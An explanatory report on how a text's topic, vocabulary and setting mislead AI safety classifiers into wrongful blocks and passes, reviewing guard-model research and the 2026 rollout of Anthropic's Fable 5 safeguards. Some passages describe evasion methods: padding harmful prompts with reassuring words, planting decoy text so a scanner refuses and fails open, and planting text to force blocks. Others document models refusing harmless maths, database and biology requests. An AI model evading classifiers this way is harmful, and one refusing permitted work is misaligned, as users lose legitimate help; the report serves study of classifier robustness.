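# How topical framing misleads AI safety classifiers into wrongful blocking and wrongful passing

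## What safety classifiers decide, and what a topical frame is

A safety classifier is any component that labels text, images or files as safe or unsafe. Companies that run chatbots, social networks and malware scanners use these labels to decide whether to refuse a request, delete a post or raise an alarm about a file. The label should depend on how harmful the content is, but it often depends instead on features such as the text's subject, its vocabulary or the surrounding paragraphs. A classifier with this weakness may block a student's question about how a toxin works and pass a harmful request that sounds like office correspondence.

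Much of the damage involves no attacker, because ordinary users often write about medicine, crime and computer security. But attackers can also try to exploit the weakness by changing how content looks without changing what it does. Some want harmful content to get through, and others want harmless content blocked, perhaps to sabotage someone else's work.

### Where the classifiers sit

The first safety classifier in a chatbot is the language model itself. Developers train the model to decline certain requests, so it classifies a request when it refuses, even without a separate component to do so. Developers can also adjust how readily a model refuses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety documentation, describes a stricter refusal boundary that the company applies to accounts it considers higher-risk.

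Determined users can still get past a model's refusals, so developers add guard models, which are separate language models trained or prompted to judge another model's inputs or outputs. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes input guards, which judge the user's query, from output guards, which judge the answer together with the query that led to it. Many guard models work from a fixed list of hazards. The list for Llama Guard 3 Vision, reproduced in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026), includes violent crimes, indiscriminate weapons, defamation, and "specialized advice" on financial, medical or legal matters, a category that is nearly a topic in itself.

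Other guard models receive their rules at run time. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on its gpt-oss-safeguard models describes classifiers that take a written policy along with the content and use reasoning to choose a label. An operator can therefore change the rules without retraining the model, but classification is slower.

A classifier can also combine the input and output positions. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's "exchange classifier", which checks the prompt first and then checks the answer in batches as the main model produces it. The answer is always checked together with the prompt, since it can look innocent on its own.

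An activation probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal vectors as input, rather than text. As the model processes a prompt, it computes a long vector of numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word). The simplest kind of probe multiplies each vector by a set of learned weights and averages the results into one score. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that a probe adds very little computation because the main model has already computed the vectors.

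Outside chatbots, social networks run moderation filters over posts, images and accounts. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* says that AI handles volume while people make the most nuanced and high-stakes decisions. Malware scanners have begun to use language models too. VirusTotal receives more than two million files a day and aims, in the long term, to have a model analyse every one. *Reversing at Scale* (Quintero, Bennett and Tarter, 2025) explains how this works for compiled Apple programs, which are often too large for a model to process whole. Software first extracts the most informative parts, such as entry points, imported functions, readable strings and summaries of selected functions. Google's Gemini model then writes an analysis of the extract in a single call.

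A live service usually chains several of these together, as Astra does. The model may refuse on its own. In higher-risk uses, activation classifiers run while the model writes, and if they detect a pattern that tends to precede harmful content, the system pauses the text before it reaches the user until a separate check is complete. Every conversation also passes through a two-tier monitor. The first tier, which OpenAI calls a "topical classifier", decides only whether the content concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. Flagged content goes to a slower guard model, which determines what kind of threat the answer presents, if any, and blocks high-risk answers.

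So the first tier reacts to topic on purpose. This is a sensible way to save computing, and a false alarm there only leads to a second check. Reacting to topic becomes a problem when it determines a classifier's final verdict. A less obvious problem is that harmful content the first tier doesn't recognize as biology or hacking never reaches the second tier by this route, however good the second tier is.

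### The threshold and the two errors

Most classifiers compute a score s(x) for an item x, a number that rises as the item looks more harmful, and compare it with a threshold t. The rule is short:

f(x) = unsafe if s(x) ≥ t, and safe otherwise.

A model's own refusal fits the same description except that nobody outside sees a score, only the outcome f(x).

A wrongful block, or false positive, occurs when the classifier labels harmless content unsafe or refuses it. A wrongful pass, or false negative, occurs when the classifier labels harmful content safe or gives no verdict, and the content gets through. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the classifier flags, and the false-negative rate is the share of harmful items that it misses.

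Raising the threshold t can only shrink the set of flagged items, so wrongful blocks fall or stay level and wrongful passes rise or stay level. Lowering t does the reverse. Changing t cannot reduce both errors at once. To reduce both, the operator needs a score that separates harmful items from harmless ones more cleanly.

Most of a classifier's blocks can be mistakes even when its false-positive rate is low, if harmful requests are rare. Suppose a service receives ten million harmless requests and 10,000 harmful ones, and its classifier wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless requests and catches 95% of the harmful ones. It makes 100,000 wrongful blocks and 9,500 correct ones, so about eleven of every twelve blocks are mistakes, even though the classifier is right about 99% of the time. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* show a milder version of the same effect. Meta wrongly removed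 less than 0.1% of all content produced on Facebook and Instagram, but roughly one removal in ten was an error.

Choosing the threshold t therefore means deciding which errors matter more. A common method is to fix a tolerable false-positive rate and choose the threshold that produces it on a sample of ordinary prompts. Cunningham and colleagues set theirs so that the classifier refused 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, warn that a probe's false-positive rate can drift when the underlying model is updated but the threshold is not. Kramár and colleagues instead choose the threshold that minimises a weighted sum of the two error rates, with the heaviest weight on false alarms over ordinary, unrelated traffic.

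They also use two thresholds instead of one. The probe passes items that score at or below the lower threshold and flags items that score at or above the upper one. Only items in between go to a full language model, which is slower but handles unfamiliar material better.

Anthropic made the opposite choice about errors when it released Claude Fable 5. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), it deliberately blocked almost all biology queries at launch and sent them to a less capable model, because it judged that a single misuse could be catastrophic. It knew that many legitimate users would be worse off. It later let more harmless questions through by rewriting the classifier's rules in more detail and retraining it, which changed the score and not just the threshold.

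### Separating the frame from the harm

A topical frame is the subject, vocabulary, stated setting or surrounding text in which content appears. Whether the content is harmful depends on what it asks for or does. A question about how to sharpen a chef's knife has the same harmless answer on a recipe blog and in a crime fiction workshop. If a classifier passes the question on the blog but blocks it in the workshop, it has reacted to the frame. Such errors usually come from a cue, which is a word, phrase or style that the classifier has learned to associate with one label.

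The property that such a classifier lacks is frame invariance. Write T for a change of frame, so that T(x) is the item x in its new surroundings. Then the requirement is

f(x) = f(T(x)) for every T that leaves the harm unchanged.

She and her colleagues use a special case of this. Many chatbots look up documents and paste them in beside the user's question, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). An input guard is robust by their definition if it gives a query the same label with and without the pasted documents, provided the documents are benign and don't change whether the query is safe.

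The flip rate, the share of items whose verdict changes when only the frame changes, is the natural measure of how far real classifiers fall short of the ideal. It is easy to use on unlabelled data because computing it doesn't require the right answers. But it doesn't measure accuracy. A classifier that blocks everything, for example, has a flip rate of zero. With correct labels, an evaluator can separate negative flips, which go from a correct verdict to a wrong one, from positive flips, which go from wrong to correct. If 100 of 1,000 items flip and 70 of those flips are negative, the flip rate is 10%. The new frame has corrected 30 verdicts and made 70 wrong, so accuracy has dropped by four percentage points.

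A change of frame moves an item's score from s(x) to s(T(x)), and the verdict changes only if the threshold t lies between the two. A small change in score can flip an item near the threshold, while an item far from it needs a larger one. The choice of t also affects which attack is easier. An attacker who wants a harmless item blocked has to raise its score to t, and one who wants a harmful item passed has to bring its score below t. An operator who lowers t to stop more harmful requests therefore makes it harder to get harmful items passed but easier to get harmless ones blocked.

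### Why invariance cannot be absolute

Nearly all the difficulty in the equation comes from its condition, because the setting sometimes does change what a text is for.

Biology has the clearest examples. To make a live vaccine, scientists must grow the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic also cites captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, whose developers isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A pharmacologist and a poisoner could ask the same question about one step of such work. Computer security has the same problem, since requests from defenders closely resemble requests from attackers. In these fields, the topic doesn't show whether a request is harmful, and the surrounding context may be the only evidence.

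A classifier that ignores context also makes mistakes. VirusTotal's scanner once examined a component of Hopper, a legitimate tool for taking programs apart, and correctly reported that it kept a communication channel open and handled commands that arrived through it. Remotely controlled malware does the same, and the scanner labelled the file malicious. Quintero and colleagues attribute the error to the scanner judging each file in isolation from the application it belongs to. Ignoring context can also cause a classifier to miss harm in a conversation. OpenAI tests Astra on exchanges about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent, but the whole conversation can.

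Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues described this problem in image recognition years earlier. Their 2018 paper, *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, showed that neural networks are too sensitive to changes that don't matter for the task and also too insensitive to changes that do. Training a safety classifier to disregard frames risks making it too insensitive to changes that matter. The classifier has to give the same verdict when only the frame changes and a different one when the intent changes, even if the topic and vocabulary stay the same. Two texts with similar topics and wording but different intents, and therefore different correct labels, form a counterfactual pair.

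Stated settings are hard for classifiers to handle in practice because anyone can write one. A real nurse and an impostor can type the same sentence about their job. If the classifier accepts the claim, the impostor gets through, and if it disregards the claim, the nurse loses a legitimate answer. The text alone can't show which of them wrote it. OpenAI and Anthropic both handle part of this problem outside the text, through programmes that verify professional users and then apply more permissive rules to their accounts.

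What counts as harm also depends on who wrote the policy. Anthropic counts professional virology and drug development among the things its Fable 5 classifier should block, at least for users without special access. A vaccine researcher who hits that block sees it as a mistake, even though the classifier is doing what the company intended. Published false-positive rates depend on the publisher's definition of harm, so two companies' figures may not measure the same thing.

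### Who writes the text, and who pays

According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the company's checks cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results, stored memory and content from connected services. Text that the user didn't write can therefore trigger a switch to a weaker model. By default, the conversation then stays on that model until the user changes it back, and the same text may trigger the check again if it is still there.

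That gives a third party a way in. The table sets out the main cases, starting with the one in which nobody attacks anything.

| Who writes the text | What the writer wants | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| An honest user | An ordinary answer | The user, if the topic sets off a wrongful block |
| A user with a harmful aim | A pass | The people whom the content harms, and the operator |
| A third party, in a page, file or message that someone else's model reads | A block | The user whose work stops, and the operator who has to deal with the complaint |
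| A third party, in a post or file that a filter inspects | A pass | The people who see the post or open the file |

The third row is the least familiar because security testers have traditionally checked whether bad content can get past a filter, and a filter that blocks too much seems merely annoying by comparison. But a stranger who can make a model stop working can sabotage a company whose staff or software agents depend on it.

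An apparent block can also result in a wrongful pass. Some malware authors put decoy text in their files to trigger a safety refusal in the model that scans them. The refusal looks like a block, but it leaves the scanner without a verdict on the file. If the system fails open, meaning it lets an item through when the classifier gives no usable verdict, the malware passes.

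## How classifiers come to treat topic as a sign of harm

A safety classifier learns from examples that people or other language models have labelled safe or unsafe without giving reasons. Training adjusts the classifier until its outputs match the labels, and the classifier can use any feature that improves the match. If nearly every training text about poison is labelled unsafe, the word "poison" predicts the label almost as well as an understanding of the writer's purpose would, and it is much easier to learn.

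Researchers call this shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey, defines a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder test conditions. The word "poison" may be real evidence of harm in the training data, but it is not good evidence when the classifier is used on text from a toxicology class.

*DeShortcut-Align* (2026), a paper on safety training for reasoning models, suggests why a large neural network would rely on an easy feature when it could also learn a harder one. The paper divides a prompt into superficial features, such as sensitive words and formatting, and the content that reveals harmful intent. Training changes a model most while its error is large. Learning the superficial features reduces the error quickly, which leaves little error to drive the slower learning of intent. The paper presents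 this as an intuitive explanation of its training results, not as a proof.

*The Autonomy Tax* (2026), a study of defences for AI agents, describes how a model trained to resist attacks learns P(attack | w appears in x), the probability that a text x is an attack given that it contains the word w, instead of assessing the threat itself. Such a model can catch fewer attacks than it did before the defence training and raise more false alarms.

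### How far one cue can move a verdict

Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how strong a cue can be. Suppose a classifier has learned the frequencies in its training data perfectly and treats every cue as independent of the others. It is easiest to work in odds, p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that a text is unsafe:

odds with the cue = odds without it × P(cue | unsafe) / P(cue | safe).

If a danger word appears in 90% of unsafe training texts and 5% of safe ones, it multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 0.90/0.05 = 18. A harmless text that would have a 10% chance of being unsafe, judging by everything else in it, has odds of 1 to 9. Adding the danger word raises those odds to 18 to 9, or 2 to 1, which is a probability of 67%. A classifier with a 50% threshold would then wrongly block the text because of that one word.

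A reassuring cue lowers the odds that a text is unsafe. If it appears in 1% of unsafe texts and 10% of safe ones, it multiplies the odds by 0.1. A harmful text that starts with an 80% probability of being unsafe, or odds of 4 to 1, drops to 0.4 to 1, or 29%, and the classifier passes it. In a text that contains both the reassuring cue and the danger word, the multipliers combine to 1.8, so the reassuring cue cancels most of the danger word's effect.

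The multiplier of 18 is correct for the training data, but it becomes wrong when the classifier is used where people write differently. On a hospital's chatbot, the danger word might appear in 60% of harmless questions. The classifier would still multiply the odds of harm by 18, although the correct multiplier there would be 0.90/0.60 = 1.5, which would raise the harmless text's estimated probability of harm from 10% to only 14%.

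The independence assumption is unrealistic, since words on one topic tend to appear together. Two danger words with a multiplier of 18 each would take the harmless text from 10% to 97%, even if the second word added almost no new information. A neural network can learn that the words overlap, so it may avoid this error. The calculation therefore shows only a possible effect, and experiments are needed to measure how cues affect a real classifier.

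### Identity terms in toxicity models

An early case involved words for groups of people. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) examined a neural network trained on 127,820 Wikipedia discussion-page comments that human raters had labelled toxic or not. The network gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements in which people described themselves as gay.

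The cause was in the data, where the word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall. About 9.6% of the comments in the test set were toxic. If the training set had the same share, the word multiplied the odds that a comment was toxic by about 13, which isn't far from the invented figure of 18. *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (2020) reports that 868 comments in the released data contained the word and 57.4% of them were toxic. A classifier that used only this word would be most accurate if it flagged all 868, including about 370 harmless ones.

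The pattern didn't hold for every group. Of the 51 identity terms Dixon and colleagues checked, "feminist" was no more common in toxic comments than elsewhere, and "bisexual" was rarer in them. So the problem was less the subject of identity than the particular words that abusive commenters used. To test whether the data was responsible, the researchers retrained the network with 4,620 extra harmless passages chosen to correct the imbalance, and the bias fell. Adding the same number of random passages didn't have this effect.

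Later models still score groups differently. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (2025) tested seven moderation systems on more than 1.3 million synthetic sentences covering 125 groups. The systems gave identical sentences markedly different scores, and they disagreed especially widely about certain groups. This is evidence of inconsistency, but unlike Dixon and colleagues' work, the paper doesn't trace the differences to training data.

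### Keyword bias in guard models

The grammar of a request can be a cue, just as a sensitive word can. In *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025) examined the training data of WildGuard, an open guard model. Language models had generated much of this data, and the harmless prompts were usually questions, while the harmful ones were usually commands to write something.

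To find the words most tied to each label, the researchers used a statistic called local mutual information:

LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) · log( p(y | w) / p(y) ).

A word scores highly for a label only if the two often occur together and the label is more likely when the word is present. The top five words or symbols for the "safe" label were all ordinary parts of a question. Words associated with "safe" made up 33% of the average harmless training prompt but under 10% of the average harmful one. Words associated with "harmful" made up 17% of the average harmless prompt and 34% of the average harmful one.

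Tasawong and colleagues then tested whether guards relied on these words. They gave WildGuard and NVIDIA's NemoGuard meaningless lists drawn from the 100 words most associated with harm. Longer lists generally led to more blocks, while longer lists of random words did not. A list of menacing words has no obviously correct label, but the opposite test avoids this problem. When the researchers added words associated with safety to 683 harmful prompts, NemoGuard wrongly passed 135 of them and WildGuard wrongly passed 20. Based on the guards' usual detection rates on the same benchmark, they would have passed roughly 40 and 5 without the added words. So both guards responded to the words, but WildGuard still caught 97% of the prompts.

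The evidence from ordinary benchmarks is correlational. In the JailbreakBench test set, the harmless prompts contain nearly as many harm-associated words as the harmful ones. WildGuard caught 99% of the harmful prompts there, but about 31% of its blocks were wrong. In XSTest, another test set, the harmless prompts use a mix of words similar to that in WildGuard's harmless training examples, and only 1.6% of its blocks were wrong. But the two benchmarks differ in other ways, including how hard their prompts are.

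XSTest also provides evidence that WildGuard has learned something about content and doesn't merely count keywords. XSTest's harmful prompts contain more reassuring words than its harmless ones (36% against 29%), yet WildGuard caught 91.5% of the harmful prompts.

The cues can also help. Tasawong and colleagues estimated their effect by shuffling each prompt's words, which removes the meaning but keeps the vocabulary, and then subtracting the shuffled prompt's score from the original. When they fully discounted the harm-associated words, the share of WildGuard's blocks that were correct rose from 69% to 75%, averaged over the six benchmarks, but the share of harmful prompts it caught fell from 94% to 86%. Discounting the reassuring words caught more harmful prompts but also caused more wrongful blocks. Simply suppressing a cue therefore reduces one kind of error but increases the other, much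 as moving the threshold does.

Developers still use this dataset. In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) trained a new guard model on WildGuard's training set. A model with a different design may pick up the dataset's imbalances to a different degree. GLiGuard also has a fixed rule that marks an answer safe if it detects a refusal. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) covers a related shortcut that guard models learn from refusal phrases.

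### One imbalance, errors in both directions

The clearest evidence that a single imbalance can cause both errors comes from models that answer questions about images. In *Safety Mirage*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) studied VLGuard, a dataset that developers use to train such models to refuse. More than 80% of the harmless queries began with the same everyday word, while another word, equally unrelated to harm, appeared only in unsafe queries. The second word has no finite multiplier in the odds formula because its frequency in safe texts is zero.

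The researchers fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5, a small open model with 7 billion parameters, on this data. They then reworded harmful queries to open with the reassuring word and harmless queries to open with the other word.

| LLaVA-1.5 7B | Harmful queries answered: original wording | Harmful queries answered: new opening | Harmless queries refused: original wording | Harmless queries refused: new opening |
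|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 64.3% | 90.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| After safety training | 0.2% | 55.0% | 4.5% | 91.8% |

On the original wording, safety training looks almost completely successful. The last column shows its effect most clearly. The new opening had no effect on harmless queries before training, but afterwards it led the model to refuse almost all of them. The figures for harmful queries need more careful reading because the researchers tried each reworded query three times and counted a success if any attempt worked. Extra attempts alone don't explain the result, though, because paraphrases without the reassuring word remained ineffective against the trained model.

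Chen and colleagues also hid the opening word from the model and measured the probability of a refusal. The probability rose when they hid the reassuring word and fell when they hid the other word. This is causal evidence, but it comes from small models and an unusually lopsided dataset. The effect might be much weaker in a model trained on more varied examples.

A similar problem occurs in models trained to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) found that inserting a single token common in attack data raised false refusals by up to 50%. The defended models' accuracy also fell by up to 40% on topics outside the defence's training data.

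### How refusals become attached to harmless cues

A harmful request usually has harmless parts. Someone who asks for help making a fraudulent advertisement may begin politely, mention a product and ask for a video. Refusal training pairs the entire request with a refusal, so the polite opening and the mention of a video can also become cues for refusal. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) call these harmless cues "refusal triggers" in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*.

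To isolate them, the researchers had GPT-4o remove the harmful content from each harmful training request and keep everything else. They checked that GPT-4o would answer the cleaned version, then measured how often other models refused it before and after safety training. The training minimised a weighted sum:

loss = α · (loss on harmful requests) + (1 − α) · (loss on harmless requests).

The first term rewards refusals and the second rewards helpful answers. Before training, an "uncensored" variant of Llama 3 refused only 3.6% of the cleaned requests. After training only on refusals (α = 1), it refused all of them. With α = 0.2, which gives most of the weight to harmless requests, it still refused 71%.

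Xue and colleagues then had GPT-4o rewrite the cleaned requests in three steps, each further from the original. With α = 0.2, the refusal rate was 71% for close paraphrases, 64% for versions that could drop one detail, and 45% for loose versions that could drop several. The rate also fell for a Llama 2 model trained by a somewhat different method, from 66% to 32%. The comparison before and after training is good evidence that the training created the refusals. The decline with distance suggests that similarity to the harmful requests matters, but the loosest versions are also more general, which could account for part of the decline.

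The researchers also compared Llama 2's internal vectors for harmless test questions with its vectors for the cleaned requests. Questions the model refused were closer to the cleaned requests than questions it answered were. This is only a correlation, so closeness might cause the refusals, or some other property of the questions might cause both.

After training with a standard set of harmless instructions as the second term, the Llama 3 variant refused 96% of grade-school maths problems and 99% of database tasks, having refused almost none before. A Qwen 2.5 model given the same training refused 30% of the maths problems. Xue and colleagues note that ordinary database commands include words that sound dangerous in a safety context. That is a plausible explanation for the database refusals but does little to explain the maths refusals, and the Llama model may simply have learned to refuse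 nearly everything. These were small experiments on models with little prior safety training, so the percentages aren't reliable estimates for commercial chatbots. The researchers also identified refusals by searching for stock phrases, which can miss refusals worded unusually.

### Topics without any danger words

Classifiers can also wrongly block text that contains no offensive or sensitive words. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, collected nearly 78,000 online comments that human raters had not marked as toxic and asked GPT-4o whether each was toxic. The model wrongly flagged about half of the comments that contained offensive terms and under 7% of the rest. Because comments without such terms were far more numerous, they still made up about 42% of the wrongful flags.

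Wang and colleagues wanted to know which topics the models associated with these comments. They took short comments without offensive terms and asked the model that had judged each one to imagine who probably wrote it and in what situation. For every topic, they then measured whether the imagined scene was closer to the topic than the comment itself was, using a program that turns texts into vectors and compares them. A model's index for a topic is

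I = (share of comments whose scene is closer to the topic) − (share whose scene is further from it).

They computed the index for wrongly flagged comments and subtracted the index for comments the model had correctly passed. A positive difference means that the topic appears more strongly in the scenes behind wrongful flags. The study covered three older models, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 8B, with up to 5,000 comments of each kind per model. The differences for debate, conspiracy and politics were strongly positive in all three. They were weakly positive for workplace and healthcare, and negative for education. GPT-4 Turbo made the fewest wrongful flags but had the strongest associations with debate, conspiracy and politics.

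All of this evidence is correlational. A model may invent a political scene for a comment it flagged for some other reason, and Wang and colleagues say that the scenes are not explanations. Many of the topics also came from scenes for wrongly flagged comments, which biases the differences upwards.

For that reason they added a controlled test with 5,000 harmless comments. Before each comment they put a short introduction that placed it in a political or workplace discussion, attributed it to a Democrat or a Republican, or gave no particular setting. GPT-3.5 flagged 0.98% of the comments with the neutral introduction, 1.36% with the Democratic one, 1.88% with the political one, and 2.14% with the Republican one. GPT-4 flagged 0.60% with the neutral introduction and 0.86% with the political one. Llama flagged 5.56% with the neutral introduction, 6.62% with the Republican one, and 5.02% with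 the workplace one.

The frame changes verdicts, but by about one percentage point at most. The test used only one sentence pattern, and its introductions changed the speaker along with the topic, so it can't fully separate their effects. The results also don't support using the associations to predict which model a frame will affect most. GPT-4 Turbo had the sharpest associations, yet GPT-4's verdicts moved less than the other two models' verdicts.

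### Why standard tests can miss the shortcut

Popular test sets often preserve the link between cue and harm, which makes it harder for developers to notice that a classifier is using the cue as a shortcut. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, analysed AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests widely used to test whether models refuse. They counted the most frequent words and phrases of up to three words and found many "triggering cues", their term for expressions with openly negative or sensitive connotations. These include names of crimes and phrases made of neutral words that sound incriminating in a harmful request, such as a stated wish to avoid being caught.

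The collections are also repetitive. More than 45% of AdvBench's 520 requests are near-copies of another request at a similarity threshold of 0.95. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% are unique. Golchin and Wetter applied the same measure to an equally large sample of school maths problems and found 94% unique. HarmBench is less repetitive, with 16% duplicates at the looser threshold, compared with 3.5% for its maths sample.

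They argue that real attackers rarely reveal harmful intent so openly. Their counts don't establish this, since they compared the requests with maths problems rather than records of actual attacks, and some people surely do ask for harmful things in plain words. Either way, the repetition is a problem because the 520 requests test far fewer than 520 different situations. Training on requests like these could also teach a classifier to treat explicitness, meaning how plainly a request states its aim, as a sign of harm. A classifier that had learned little beyond the overt phrases could still score well on AdvBench, and the score would give its developer no reason to look further.

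## Legitimate requests blocked because of their topic

Developers sometimes release a classifier knowing that it reacts to topic. Anthropic did this in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5, then its most capable public model. The model's *System Card* (2026) describes new classifiers that fire when they "detect topics related to" cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation (copying a model by training another one on its answers) or frontier AI development.

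These classifiers are separate from Fable 5, which rarely refused harmless prompts in Anthropic's general tests. When a classifier flagged a request in Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user saw a notice. By default, flagged requests sent through Fable 5's programming interface (API) failed, and the developer received a reason.

A small group of vetted cyber defenders got the same underlying model without the cybersecurity classifiers, under the name Mythos 5. Anthropic said in its launch post that it preferred overly broad safeguards to a later release. The broad safeguards did provide some protection. When an outside tester sent Fable 5 single-message requests for help with cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreaks (techniques for getting past a model's safeguards), it complied with none.

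### How often the classifiers fired

Anthropic reported at launch that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes correct blocks as well as mistaken ones, and it is a share of all sessions, including the many that had nothing to do with a sensitive topic, so it isn't a false-positive rate. If 4% of sessions concern biology and the classifier diverts 90% of those, biologists lose access to the model in nine out of ten biology sessions, even though only 3.6% of all sessions are affected.

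Independent benchmark tests give some idea of how safeguards affect performance on sensitive subjects. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the safeguards cut Fable 5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18% to 55.56%, moving it from second place to 94th. Most people would call the lost answers wrongful blocks because these are exam questions, even though Anthropic had chosen to divert most biology and chemistry questions.

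The same article covers Agents' Last Exam, a test of longer tasks. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall. If the overall rate is a simple weighted average, the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks. Those tasks may have been harder or easier than the rest, so the gap between the two pass rates isn't a clean measure of how much the switch lowered performance.

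Individual users reported blocks on AI alignment papers, bioelectricity and ordinary mathematics. These reports show what can trigger a classifier but not how often it happens. Anthropic's launch policy would lead to blocks on bioelectricity, which is part of biology, but ordinary mathematics falls under none of the published categories. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

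### The safeguard that users could not see

The classifier for frontier AI development originally worked differently from the others. It targeted requests such as help with building the systems that train large models or with designing AI chips. According to the first version of the system card, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Fable 5 would answer these requests itself instead of handing them to another model, but Anthropic would make the answers less effective without notifying the user. The listed methods included changing the prompt, altering the model's internal activations, and adjusting a small part of its weights. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

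Researchers found the passage within hours of the launch on 9 June. Goldman quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, calling it "appalling" to lose access to a leading model in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called it "secret sabotage" and thought it would strengthen the claim that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, posted invented, satirical replies in which the model turned away people using AI to study cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

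Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, argued that because Anthropic was still using its best model for its own frontier research, hindering everyone else would let the frontier advance while concentrating power in the company already ahead. His argument applies even to an open restriction.

Anthropic changed course on 10 June. Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and API users would be told why. The company apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" but kept the restriction. Its terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to build competing models. Anthropic argues in the system card that enforcing this rule with classifiers avoids helping the developers most willing to break it, who might lack adequate safeguards of their own. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that a spokesperson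 also cited national security, saying the safeguards would keep foreign adversaries from using Claude to optimise their chips. The company said the restrictions did not affect the vast majority of coding and machine-learning work.

The reversal addressed the secrecy but not Howard's objection, since Anthropic could still use the model for work it restricted for others. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should drop the whole category of refusals.

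### Why visible blocks can cause more mistakes

Willison also quotes Anthropic's explanation for hiding the safeguard. Attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can have a narrower target, which would let the company release the model quickly with very few false positives.

An attacker who sees a block knows immediately that the classifier flagged the request, and can keep changing it until a version passes. If the classifier covers only a narrow set of requests, a slightly different one may get through. The developer can extend the coverage to similar requests, but some of those are harmless. With a hidden safeguard, the attacker receives an answer either way and can't easily tell which requests triggered it.

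A researcher whom the classifier flags by mistake can't tell that the answer was deliberately weakened. They might trust it or spend days looking for a fault in their own code. They also can't report the mistake, so the developer loses its best source of information about false positives. Anthropic could have looked for mistakes itself, since it retains Fable 5 traffic for 30 days partly for that purpose, but outsiders had no way to check its claim of very few false positives. The 0.03% figure doesn't confirm that claim, because it counts correct and mistaken interventions together and could be low simply because few people work on frontier AI development.

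When Anthropic made the safeguard visible, it warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. We would expect this from its explanation, but Anthropic published no error rates for the two versions, so the size of the trade-off is unknown.

### The classifier added in July

Anthropic suspended Fable 5 after three days on sale. On 12 June the US government had imposed export controls on the model after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the model identified several software vulnerabilities for the researchers and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that several less capable models could do the same, and it classed the result as routine defensive work. It still trained a new classifier against the technique before restoring access on 1 July.

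The new classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but gave no figure for that increase.

Anthropic calls its broader approach a "safety margin". It deliberately sets the classifiers to block requests that are probably harmless, and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Suppose, as a simplification, that every harmful request scores at least h and the company sets the blocking threshold t below h. An attacker then has to lower a harmful request's score by more than h − t to get it past the classifier. A weaker jailbreak can only unblock requests that score between t and h, which are unlikely to do much harm. But the classifier also blocks every harmless request in that range, whether or not anyone is attacking.

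If the classifier gives high scores to anything that mentions a software vulnerability, a wide margin will include a lot of ordinary programming requests. Retraining can lower the scores of those harmless requests.

### What later updates changed

In August, after rewriting the classifier's rules and retraining it, Anthropic reported that fallbacks on biology had dropped by about 85% in its tests. It expected the most improvement on everyday questions, such as what a lab result or a symptom means. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered a fallback.

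Anthropic also checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests. If it did, roughly 85% of the earlier biology fallbacks were unnecessary under the company's later rules. This is probably the best available estimate of the share of biology blocks that were mistakes, though it comes from the company's tests. It doesn't measure what share of harmless biology questions the classifier blocked.

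Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports a reduction of 85% for medical and biology questions and, for some users only, roughly 60% per session for cybersecurity. The biology figure matches the one from August, so both may describe the same improvement. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the model still has additional safeguards that block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks.

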